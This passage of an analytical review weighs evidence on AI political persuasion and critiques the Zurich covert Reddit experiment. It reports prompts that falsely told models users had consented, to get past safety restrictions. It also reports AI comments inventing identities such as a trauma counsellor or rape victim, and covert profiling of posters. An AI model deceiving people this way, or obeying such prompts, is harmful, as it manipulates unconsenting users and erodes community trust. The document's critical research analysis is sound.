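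An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the election experiments of Lin and colleagues did not measure real behaviour such as voting. Ethics also limits what experiments can measure. Akbulut and colleagues designed theirs around low-level harms because they considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm. As a result, experimenters know more about small actions, such as signing a petition, than about the decisions with the most serious consequences for people.

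### Why the effect may be larger

Ordinary use of chatbots also differs from a survey in ways that could make them more persuasive, most obviously because people use them repeatedly. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits generally accept that the effect of a single exposure to partisan media fades quickly and that the effects of several exposures accumulate.

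A rough calculation shows what this could mean for chatbots. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each worth 12.9 pp. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the effect never falls below 0.4 × 12.9 = 5.2 pp. If each one adds a full 12.9 pp to whatever is left, the effect just before the next conversation approaches

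$$12.9 \times (0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + \dots) = 12.9 \times \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 8.6 \text{ pp}$$

Both figures are well above the 1.9 pp that remained from the contests of 2026. The second is probably too high, since people reach the end of the scale and get tired of hearing the same case. Non-experimental evidence is hard to interpret. *The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) found that people who received more online advertisements from a party were more likely to vote for it, but parties aim their advertisements at people already inclined to vote for them.

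Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective between people who already have a relationship. It is unclear whether an assistant that someone has used every day for two years is more like a stranger or a friend.

A shopping study provides some evidence that people fail to notice when an assistant is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants were largely unaware that a chatbot was promoting certain products. An explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label beside the products did not solve the problem. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which disclosure worked. One possible explanation, proposed in the shopping study, is that the label told people something about the product without making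 them see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

Finally, many users bring up politics themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal is already paying attention, and no campaign had to buy an advertisement to start the conversation. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British survey in which about 13% of eligible voters said they had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. The 12.9 pp effect does not apply to these voters, because ordinary chatbots are not instructed to argue for one side. Still, 13% is far more than the advertisements on Meta achieved.

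### Which input matters most

Doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, so we compare the factors by how far each could plausibly vary. The table starts from the effect of 0.019 percentage points that remains months after 1% of an electorate talked to the chatbot, and changes one input at a time. "Carry-over" is the share of a survey effect that also occurs in ordinary life. The starting figure assumes 100%, which is generous.

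| Input | Range | Average change months later (pp) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 4.7 to 15.9 pp | 0.007 to 0.023 | 3 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 3% to 26% | 0.004 to 0.034 | 9 |
| Carry-over from survey to ordinary life | 1% to 60% | 0.0002 to 0.011 | 60 |
| Share of the electorate that has a conversation | 0.01% to 13% | 0.0002 to 0.25 | 1,300 |

The range for immediate effects runs from the effect of untrained human persuaders to that of the most persuasive AI settings of 2025. The range for lasting effects reflects the uncertainty in the 2026 follow-up, and the range for carry-over comes from the experts' guesses. The lower limit for conversations is an invented figure for a campaign that reaches one voter in 10,000.

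Exposure matters most by a wide margin, and persuasiveness, which most experiments focus on, matters least. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general, but the argument assumes that exposure can vary freely. A company whose assistant already has 100 million users cannot easily multiply its audience by a hundred, but it can change how the assistant talks to them, so persuasiveness is the input that matters for that company.

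The table also shows that carry-over is the second-largest source of uncertainty. A platform can count conversations from its records, but estimating carry-over requires an experiment outside the survey.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues used their advertising trials to estimate the cost of exposing people to AI persuasion. A conversation cost $3.68 through the unpaid invitation on Meta, $2.64 when they offered people a dollar, and $2.39 on Prolific. They assumed that each conversation raised support by 5 points, the increase that remained after about a month in their survey experiment, and so estimated costs of $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for campaign videos.

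The comparison is less favourable to chatbots than it looks, because Chen and colleagues assumed that videos would keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest of the experts' guesses, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. They state this openly and call the assumption about videos conservative, but the result depends on it. At the experts' median of 14%, a video view costing 5 cents produces an effect of 0.7 points, and the cost per persuaded voter falls from $100 to about $7. Applying the same 14% to chatbots raises their cost per persuaded voter to between roughly $340 and $530. Newer models are more persuasive, but doubling the effect would only halve those figures.

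Their conclusion about scale is more robust. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000, even if the chatbot lost none of its effect outside the survey. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters under the pessimistic assumption about videos, or 294,000 under the median one.

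### What the conversation replaces

All of these figures set $d$ to zero. Tappin's 2026 argument that a chatbot's effect depends on the comparison also applies to whole populations. Suppose each conversation in the example replaces one with a professional canvasser arguing the same case. The AI's effect was 5.9 pp larger than the canvassers', so the net change on the day is 0.059 pp instead of 0.129 pp. If the conversation replaces ten minutes of looking at holiday photographs, the net change remains 0.129 pp. If it replaces material from the opposing campaign, $d$ is negative and the net change is larger than 0.129 pp.

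People who ask an AI a question would often otherwise have used a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports randomised trials in which people learned about as much about politics from either one. Switching from search to AI would therefore change little about what people know, though it could still change what they conclude. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers need to find out whether, for whom and how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion before they can translate effects per conversation into effects on society.

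### How this compares with advertising

Political scientists spent years measuring the effects of campaign advertisements before chatbots arrived, and mostly found them small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments and found this was true whatever the message and whoever received it. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of the average advertisement tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Opinions on policy are easier to move, and professional video advertisements shift them by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

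Experiments in real campaigns have found smaller effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. It found no evidence that the advertising changed turnout on average, and only small shifts in opposite directions among people leaning towards Biden and towards Trump. Chen and colleagues also cite Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections, which found minimal persuasive effects.

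None of those campaigns used a chatbot, and a conversation may lose less of its effect outside a survey than an advertisement does, but there needs to be a reason to expect this. If chatbots are four times as persuasive as advertisements in a survey and lose the same share of their effect in a campaign, their effect in the campaign would be four times the very small effect of advertisements.

### Whether cheap AI can raise exposure

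In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that fears about AI persuasion are likely to outstrip reality. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

The low cost of AI does not by itself raise exposure to chatbots that people have to be invited to. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid per conversation, so a free model would have saved them about 1%. Nearly all the rest went on getting people's attention.

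The reply is stronger where AI joins conversations that are already happening. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that users summon chatbots into public arguments. A human operation can only post as much as its staff can write, and AI removes that limit. But readers still have limited time, so each operation's posts compete with everyone else's. Platforms can also require proof that an account belongs to a person.

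In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to matter most where it helps less capable groups produce content and monitor people, and where governments that control its development build their preferred narratives into it. Those governments would not need to advertise, because people come to the chatbot. If 13% of an electorate each had one slanted conversation, and the slant persuaded as well as open argument did in the experiments, average opinion would move by 1.7 percentage points at first, and 0.25 points would remain months later. The assumption about the slant is generous, because a chatbot that has to keep its users' trust would probably need to push more gently.

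## The covert experiment on Reddit: design and results

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion outside a survey by posting AI-written arguments on r/changemyview from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. They first told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, and the moderators told users in April.

After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Their results appear in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract of two pages plus references and figures. The original is no longer public, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy the site had downloaded. The abstract has not been peer-reviewed and is too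 short to contain the full analysis.

### What a delta records

Every direct reply to a post on r/changemyview must challenge some part of the poster's opinion, while replies to other comments may agree with it. The Next Web (2019) quotes the forum's rule that users should reply with a delta and an explanation to any comment that changed their view, even if they did not write the post. A program called DeltaBot counts the deltas, and a leaderboard ranks the commenters who have earned the most.

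Deltas appeal to researchers because people award them unprompted, in discussions they started themselves. They aren't paid to read the replies and have no experimenter to please. But a delta is a coarse measure, because it can stand for a full reversal, a modified view, or a concession, where someone acknowledges a good point without really changing their mind. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of the forum's discussions, separates these three outcomes.

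The Zurich researchers' own example shows how little it can take to earn a delta. A poster had argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter objected that this would breed resentment among colleagues, and won a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another commenter won a delta by suggesting higher pay for all teachers. Neither delta shows that the poster gave up the original idea. Each could reflect a shift of 2 points or 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, so a delta rate cannot be converted into the percentage points of a survey experiment.

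A delta also records a user's view only at the moment they award it. Most of AI's effect in the 2026 contests with debaters faded within months, and the Zurich researchers report no follow-up that could show whether the changes of mind in their experiment lasted any longer. Writing out an explanation for a delta might help a change of mind last, or users might do it only to be polite.

The users who awarded deltas had come to have their views challenged, on a forum that honours those who concede. They may be more open to argument than most people, or may simply enjoy it more. Either way, their responses are a poor guide to how someone would react to an unwanted political argument in the comments on a holiday photo.

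### From a post to a reply

The system began by filtering new posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, removed any that needed knowledge of events after December 2023, where the training data of the oldest model in the study ended. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three arms, balancing them by topic and by how difficult the post was to read:

- In the generic arm, the models saw only the post's title and text.
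- In the personalised arm, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the reply received those guesses along with the post.
- In the community-aligned arm, the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas before the experiment, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

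The system wrote 16 draft replies to each post. In the generic and personalised arms, the drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Another model chose the winner by comparing drafts in pairs over four knockout rounds. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, centred on about 15 minutes.

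According to The Decoder, the instructions to the models also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and said that the models need not worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, describe this as a way around the models' safety restrictions. An honest prompt might have produced refusals or more cautious replies, so the results apply to models whose restrictions have already been bypassed. Bypassing them is a reasonable approximation of what a propagandist would do.

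### The results

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that remained after they discarded deleted posts. The table gives the share of comments that won a delta. The last two columns show how each arm ranks against individual human users. "Regulars" had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

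| Comments | Won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regulars | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

Random assignment supports comparisons only between the three AI arms. Personalised replies won deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If the arms were equal in size, each had about 159 posts, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower to almost 10 points higher. The experiment did not establish a benefit from personal data, but it was too small to rule out a large one. A small benefit is more likely, because Hackenburg and Tappin found one in much larger experiments.

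The personal data were also limited to five guessed traits, and the abstract contains no check on whether the guesses were right. The model in the generic arm already had the poster's own explanation of what they believed and why, which is probably more useful for changing their mind than their age or location.

The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the others. By the same rough calculation, the gap is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Imitating replies that had succeeded before may be a poor way to persuade, and training on successful conversations did not help in the 2025 survey experiments either. But the gap may also reflect the choice of models, since this arm used one and the others used three. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) complained in *META*, the post that revealed the experiment to users, that the mixture of models made the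 findings hard to interpret. The complaint is justified for this comparison, but less so for personalised against generic replies, because both of those arms used the same three models.

### No post was left alone

The experiment's most widely covered finding, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, does not rest on random assignment and is not quite a comparison of persuasive effects.

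Every post in the experiment received an AI comment, so there was no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. That number could be high, because humans on the forum were also trying to change people's minds. For example, a post might attract 20 direct replies from humans, each with the baseline 2.7% chance of a delta. If those chances are independent, $1 - 0.973^{20}$, or 42%, of such posts will produce at least one delta with no AI involved.

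An AI comment that won a delta may have changed a mind that would not otherwise have changed, or it may have made a point that a human would soon have made anyway. The delta rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. People can award several deltas, so a delta for the AI did not necessarily replace one for a human. The experiment could have come much closer to measuring the AI's effect by leaving a random quarter of the posts without AI comments and comparing the share of posters in each group who awarded any delta. This would also have exposed fewer people to the experiment.

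The human baseline has a different problem because AI and human comments differed in much more than who wrote them. The scoring favoured the humans in one respect, because the researchers counted a direct reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, even for a later comment. Otherwise the comparison favoured the AI. The baseline is an average over everybody who replied, including people who wrote two hasty lines, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts and usually arrived early, when the poster was likely to be still reading.

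The researchers report that the results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, but they give no figures. They did not isolate the effect of the knockout, because all three arms used it. The nearest evidence is the modest gain from choosing among drafts in the 2025 survey experiments, which suggests that the knockout helped but was not the only cause of the results. However, choosing the best opening comment on a forum may matter more than choosing each turn of a chat.

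The percentiles address some of these objections, since a user with 30 earlier deltas presumably puts effort into their comments. Many of the individual rates are probably based on few comments, and some people rank near the top by luck, so the AI's true rank could be even higher. But unlike the software, people choose which posts to answer and when.

### Invented lives

Some of the AI's advantage may have come from lying. The CMV Mod Team found comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another comment, in which the AI posed as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter and had seen the damage done by "men vs women" arguments. The AI also claimed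 to have been a surrogate mother when it argued against banning paid surrogacy.

Personal testimony is hard to argue with, especially on a forum with rules about civility. Most human commenters who have never worked in a shelter presumably don't claim that they have, but the AI could invent a relevant personal history for every topic. Comparing its delta rate with the human rate therefore doesn't separate skill at argument from the use of invented evidence.

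The invented identities weaken the experiment as a test of whether AI reasons more persuasively than people. They are less of a problem for estimating what a dishonest operator could achieve, because such an operator would also invent people. But they make the results a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot would be if it identified itself as one, since it could not credibly claim personal experience such as having been a surrogate mother.

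### The posts that disappeared

The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%, because someone later deleted them. Deletion was probably related to the AI comment or to whether the poster changed their mind, so discarding these posts probably biased the estimates as well as making them less precise. People who post an opinion and then lose interest rarely award deltas, and their posts probably disappear more often, so dropping them raises the delta rate. A poster who has just lost an argument badly might also delete the post. Because the deletions happened after random assignment, they could also bias the comparisons between the AI arms, and the abstract does not give the number of deletions in each arm.

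If the three arms were of equal size, their delta rates imply 159 × (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090), or about 70 deltas, among the 478 posts, an overall rate of 14.6%. Equal size is a reasonable assumption because the intervals in the abstract are about as wide as arms of 159 would produce. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate over all 1,061 posts would fall to 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%.

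The human baseline would need the same correction unless it already includes comments on deleted posts, which is unclear from the abstract. If it does include them, the AI's rate could be as low as 2.4 times the human rate. If it does not, and the same share of human comments is missing, the baseline falls from 2.7% to 1.2% and the AI's rate is again 5.4 times as high. Deletion could therefore explain much of the gap between AI and human comments, but on these assumptions it does not explain all of it.

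### Two sets of totals

Press reports give larger numbers than the abstract. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in total. The researchers gave the delta figure in a statement on Reddit, as quoted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's story. The moderators' announcement contains neither number.

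Hardly any discussions had more than one AI comment, so repeat comments explain little of the difference. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, studied an archive of the AI comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. It holds 1,532 comments from 1,515 discussions, which is 454 more discussions than the 1,061 posts counted by the researchers who ran the experiment.

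Some of the extra comments may date from the end of the experiment, which was still running when the researchers wrote the abstract. The researchers had been answering about nine posts a day, so another 454 would have taken about seven weeks. That is longer than the time left, because the abstract already covers part of March and the researchers told the moderators on 17 March that the study was over. Other comments may belong to an earlier phase, since the CMV Mod Team wrote that the researchers had switched during the experiment from arguments based on values to personalised and fine-tuned ones. A few may not have appeared on r/changemyview, because the archive covers five subreddits. These possibilities have not been enough to reconcile the totals.

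The extra deltas are easier to explain, though the explanations are no easier to verify. They could come from the extra discussions, from posts that their authors later deleted, or from readers other than the poster. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives a success rate of 7.7%. That is about half the rate among the posts the researchers analysed, and close to the 6.6% from counting every deleted post as a failure.

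### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers write in the abstract that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and take this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The experiment's accounts did not blend in very well on Reddit. According to Administrata, the researchers acknowledged that Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of their 34 accounts (62%), which hid the accounts' comments from other users without telling the account owners. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment. Both claims can be true, because a filter can react to how an account behaves without detecting that its text is machine-written.

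Users' silence is also weak evidence. When the CMV Mod Team announced the experiment, they explained that the forum's Rule 3 did not prevent people from discussing the fake accounts. This suggests the rule normally discourages users from publicly calling another commenter a bot. Users who suspected an account could have reported it, ignored it or left, and a few probably replied anyway.

Shadowbans could also have distorted the delta rates. If the affected accounts kept posting replies that nobody could see, those replies could not earn a delta, and counting them would make the AI look less persuasive than it was. The abstract does not mention the bans, so their effect on the 478 posts is unknown.

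Alpert and Adams raise the opposite worry about identity, that some of the posters were themselves bots and the experiment partly measured AI persuading AI. They don't estimate how many. Random assignment would have spread bots roughly evenly across the three arms, so bots are a bigger problem for interpreting the delta rate than for comparing personalised and generic replies.

### What the comments contained

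Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to find out how the AI had argued. They gave each comment to Llama 3.3, another Meta model, with written definitions of what to look for, including claims about identity, appeals to authority and signs of agreement or disagreement. The typical comment was 226 words long.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with the other person or corrects them | 93.3% |
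| Appeals to an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Agrees with something or concedes a point | 72.6% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for its author | 42.9% |
| Claims formal training or expertise | 3.9% |

More than four in ten of the AI's comments claimed some identity, so the invented lives that moderators and journalists picked out were not isolated cases. Every such claim was false, since a language model has no job, ethnicity or childhood. The AI seldom claimed formal expertise and mostly relied on supposed personal experiences, which are harder for a stranger to check than a medical degree.

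The figure for references to the other person's identity is probably too high. Jaidka and Ahmed define these as references to the characteristics of the person the AI is arguing with, but their examples include comments that only mention teenagers or American tourists. They checked 100 cases of identity claims in general and found no systematic errors, but did not report a measure of agreement.

Jaidka and Ahmed tested their coding of cognitive biases more thoroughly. The model looked for eight biases. It found one of them, judging how common something is from one vivid case, in 43.8% of comments. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the annotators were correcting the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. Jaidka and Ahmed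 had also used the annotators' feedback on the same sample to improve the model's instructions, and they describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. They name confirmation bias as especially common in their summary, but it ranks fifth of the eight in their counts, at 24.4%.

Jaidka and Ahmed's comparison of the AI with humans is the weakest part of their analysis. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments made no appeal to authority, and that humans agreed about as often as they disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI reversed this pattern. But the AI mostly wrote opening replies, which the forum requires to challenge the post, so the rules partly explain its high rate of disagreement. A fairer test would compare the AI's replies with human opening replies from the same discussions. Jaidka and Ahmed list a comparison within discussions as a priority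 for future work.

The archive does not label comments by arm, so nobody outside the team can check The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities were part of the personalised arm. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities won more deltas. Someone could still test this by matching the archived comments to the deltas they received. But a higher success rate for those comments would not prove that the personal stories were the reason, because the AI may have told them mostly on topics where people were readier to change their minds.

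## The backlash and the university's response

The Ethics Committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan for the experiment in April 2024, seven months before the first AI comment appeared on r/changemyview. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate and, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the only one that involved bots.

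### What the ethics committee advised

The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokeswoman later listed these recommendations for Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

It is unclear whether the researchers improved the justification. They informed nobody until they had finished collecting data. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports their claim that the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. "As much as possible" could be read that way, but the third recommendation allows no such flexibility. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, so the researchers could comply only by labelling their comments or going elsewhere,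 and they did neither.

The researchers could ignore the committee's advice because its opinions have no legal force. The university says that researchers are responsible for carrying out and publishing their work, and The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the committee cannot reject a study. The researchers told Reddit users that the committee had approved their approach, but that approval means little because the committee could not have refused it.

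The plan also changed after the review. According to Alpert and Adams, the committee had approved arguments based on values, but nobody asked it to approve the later switch to replies personalised with guesses about users' age, race and politics. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling.

The university has since said that the committee intends to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments take place. The second change is more useful, because a stricter committee could still only give advice, and its advice in this case was already sound. If the committee had contacted the forum's moderators in 2024, they would have known about the experiment before it began, and they say they would have refused.

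### How the experiment became public

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers wrote to the moderators as planned and asked to debrief the forum. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, says in the Community Signal podcast interview *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that the researchers readily handed over the principal investigator's name, the list of accounts and the ethics documents. Another moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile reaction.

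The moderators took about a week to agree on a complaint to the university. MacGregor says he most wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. The researchers at first refused both. The university replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it said it had no authority to block publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal.

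On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. They withheld the researchers' names, and MacGregor says users challenged that decision most. He had to remove a death threat from the discussion, and one of the researchers wrote privately that they had received dozens.

On 28 April, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, but did not specify the demands. The next day the university told journalists that the researchers had decided not to publish. By 30 April they had closed public access to their draft.

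The researchers had apologised by the time Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) appeared on 28 May. In the apology, quoted by Research Live, they said they had acted in good faith, regretted the discomfort they had caused, and had permanently stopped using the data. MacGregor thought it read as though a communications office had edited it. He still wanted to know whether they would delete the data and whether anyone would notify the users who had talked with the bots.

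The university's account of its role changed over these weeks. It defended the value of the study in its reply to the moderators, but emphasised the committee's advice in its statements to journalists. It then told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with a formal warning to the principal investigator, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator are different people.

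Swissinfo also reported that the university was investigating internally. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal inquiry and first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. By autumn 2026, the English-language press appears not to have reported any outcome of the university's investigation, Reddit's legal demands or the commissioner's enquiries, though German-language Swiss papers may have. Jaidka and Ahmed, writing in 2026, mention the formal warning and the banned accounts but no later sanction.

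### What the critics objected to

The most common objection was that nobody had consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. In her post, which Retraction Watch quotes, she said that manipulating people through deception and without consent could not be low-risk, and cited users' reactions as evidence of harm.

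Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that researchers can sometimes conduct a study without participants' consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, she sets four conditions: the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and the researchers tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

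The experiment clearly had trouble with two of these. Hurst thinks it probably didn't qualify as low-risk, because the AI posed as a trauma therapist. The debriefing was also late and incomplete. Someone who had argued with an AI account in November could not learn of it from the moderators until late April, and then only if they saw the moderators' post or the news. Abandoning the data did at least have the same effect as letting everyone withdraw.

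The false identities would have been wrong even if readers had consented to the study. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement published by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias count the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those the researchers wronged. An invented Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter gives false evidence about what Black people think, even to readers who have agreed to be in a study. A moderator also told Retraction Watch that such accounts broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen these identities had she sat on the committee.

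Users and moderators also objected to the profiling. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the model's instructions, which cast it as an expert investigator and told it to look for implicit clues, such as regional slang or mentions of a first job. The comments were public, but few people who mention a local sports team expect a stranger to combine that with their other comments to work out their ethnicity and politics. The data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible legal violations. The experiment did not establish that the profiles made the AI more persuasive, though the researchers could not have known that in advance.

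The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised in the note that the moderators published. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, considered the rule-breaking worse than the deception alone, because members' trust in one another was based on those rules. Hurst compares the moderators to a school administration, whose permission researchers need before studying pupils. Moderators cannot consent on behalf of 3.8 million subscribers, but she treats their permission as a safeguard in addition to protections for individuals.

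Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers had considered whether a comment might traumatise an individual, but MacGregor thinks they had not considered what the experiment would do to the community.

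Nobody seems to have measured whether trust in the forum fell, so the evidence for this harm is mainly what angry users wrote. Some suspicion also predated the announcement. Before he became a moderator, MacGregor recognised one of the accounts as a bot and thought it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but he did not report it.

The affair may also harm other researchers. The Coalition's statement says that after scandals such as the one over Facebook's manipulation of users' news feeds, companies cited fears about unethical research when they restricted access to their platforms. MacGregor thinks the real tragedy is that people now distrust those best equipped to help communities deal with AI.

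### The researchers' defence

The researchers defended their experiment by pointing out that malicious actors can already do the same. Anyone can fill a forum with AI-written arguments without asking an ethics committee or telling the users afterwards. Experiments with consenting participants cannot reproduce this, so a society that relies on them may misjudge the threat. The researchers said their early results already showed an urgent need for protective measures.

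They also argued that they had limited the risks. They chose a forum where people ask others to challenge their views, and a team member read every comment before it appeared. They said none of the comments advocated a harmful position. Their accounts made about 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts, or about 0.2%. And they disclosed the experiment themselves, which a malicious operator would not have done. MacGregor believes they meant well, although he says few of his fellow moderators agree.

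The threat from malicious actors makes the question important, but it justifies this experiment only if the experiment could answer it. Sprumont, who doubts the study's scientific quality, says that "bad science is bad ethics." Christian Tarsney, a research fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the finding agreed with earlier laboratory studies. Evidence that laboratory results hold in ordinary life is what the field most lacks, but this experiment could not provide it because it had no control group.

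The review of comments was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI made false claims about its own identity in more than four in ten comments. A reviewer could hardly have missed that these claims were false, so the team must have considered them acceptable. The Atlantic also describes a comment arguing that the "controlled demolition" theory of the 9/11 attacks has some merit. It is debatable whether that position is harmful, but only the reviewers got to decide.

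A stronger defence is that the forum invites persuasion. People who post there want counter-arguments, and The Atlantic's reporter found most of the AI's comments reasonable. But the forum set conditions, including a ban on undisclosed AI. MacGregor had left most other social media and valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". This defence also weakens the case for the experiment's scientific value, because the targets of a covert influence campaign have not asked for counter-arguments.

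The researchers' claim that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible doesn't distinguish between several kinds of disclosure. Telling users which comments came from an AI would have ended the experiment as designed. Asking for consent without revealing which accounts were AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would still have told users that they were in an experiment, so the claim is reasonable in that case too.

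The researchers could, however, have asked the moderators without alerting any users. Asking would have stopped the study only because the moderators would have refused, and expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and they contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's use of archived posts from the forum.

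The 0.2% figure is a fair measure of how much the experiment added to the forum's comment traffic. It is a poor measure of the effect on individuals, because each AI reply in the main experiment went to a particular person who had written a post and was waiting for answers.

### Whether to publish the results

The moderators argued that publication would encourage more experiments on people who had not agreed to them. MacGregor worried more about a prominent journal rewarding the method than about the findings becoming known, as anyone could already find them online. Researchers build careers on publications, so if breaking a community's rules leads to one, others have a reason to do the same. He feared that the forum would become "just another sandbox for researchers".

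The argument for publication is that withholding the results cannot undo whatever harm the experiment did to users, and it reduces the benefit to society. According to The Decoder, the researchers also thought their findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation. The Atlantic's reporter criticized the experiment but still thought it a shame that probably nobody would ever fully assess its claims.

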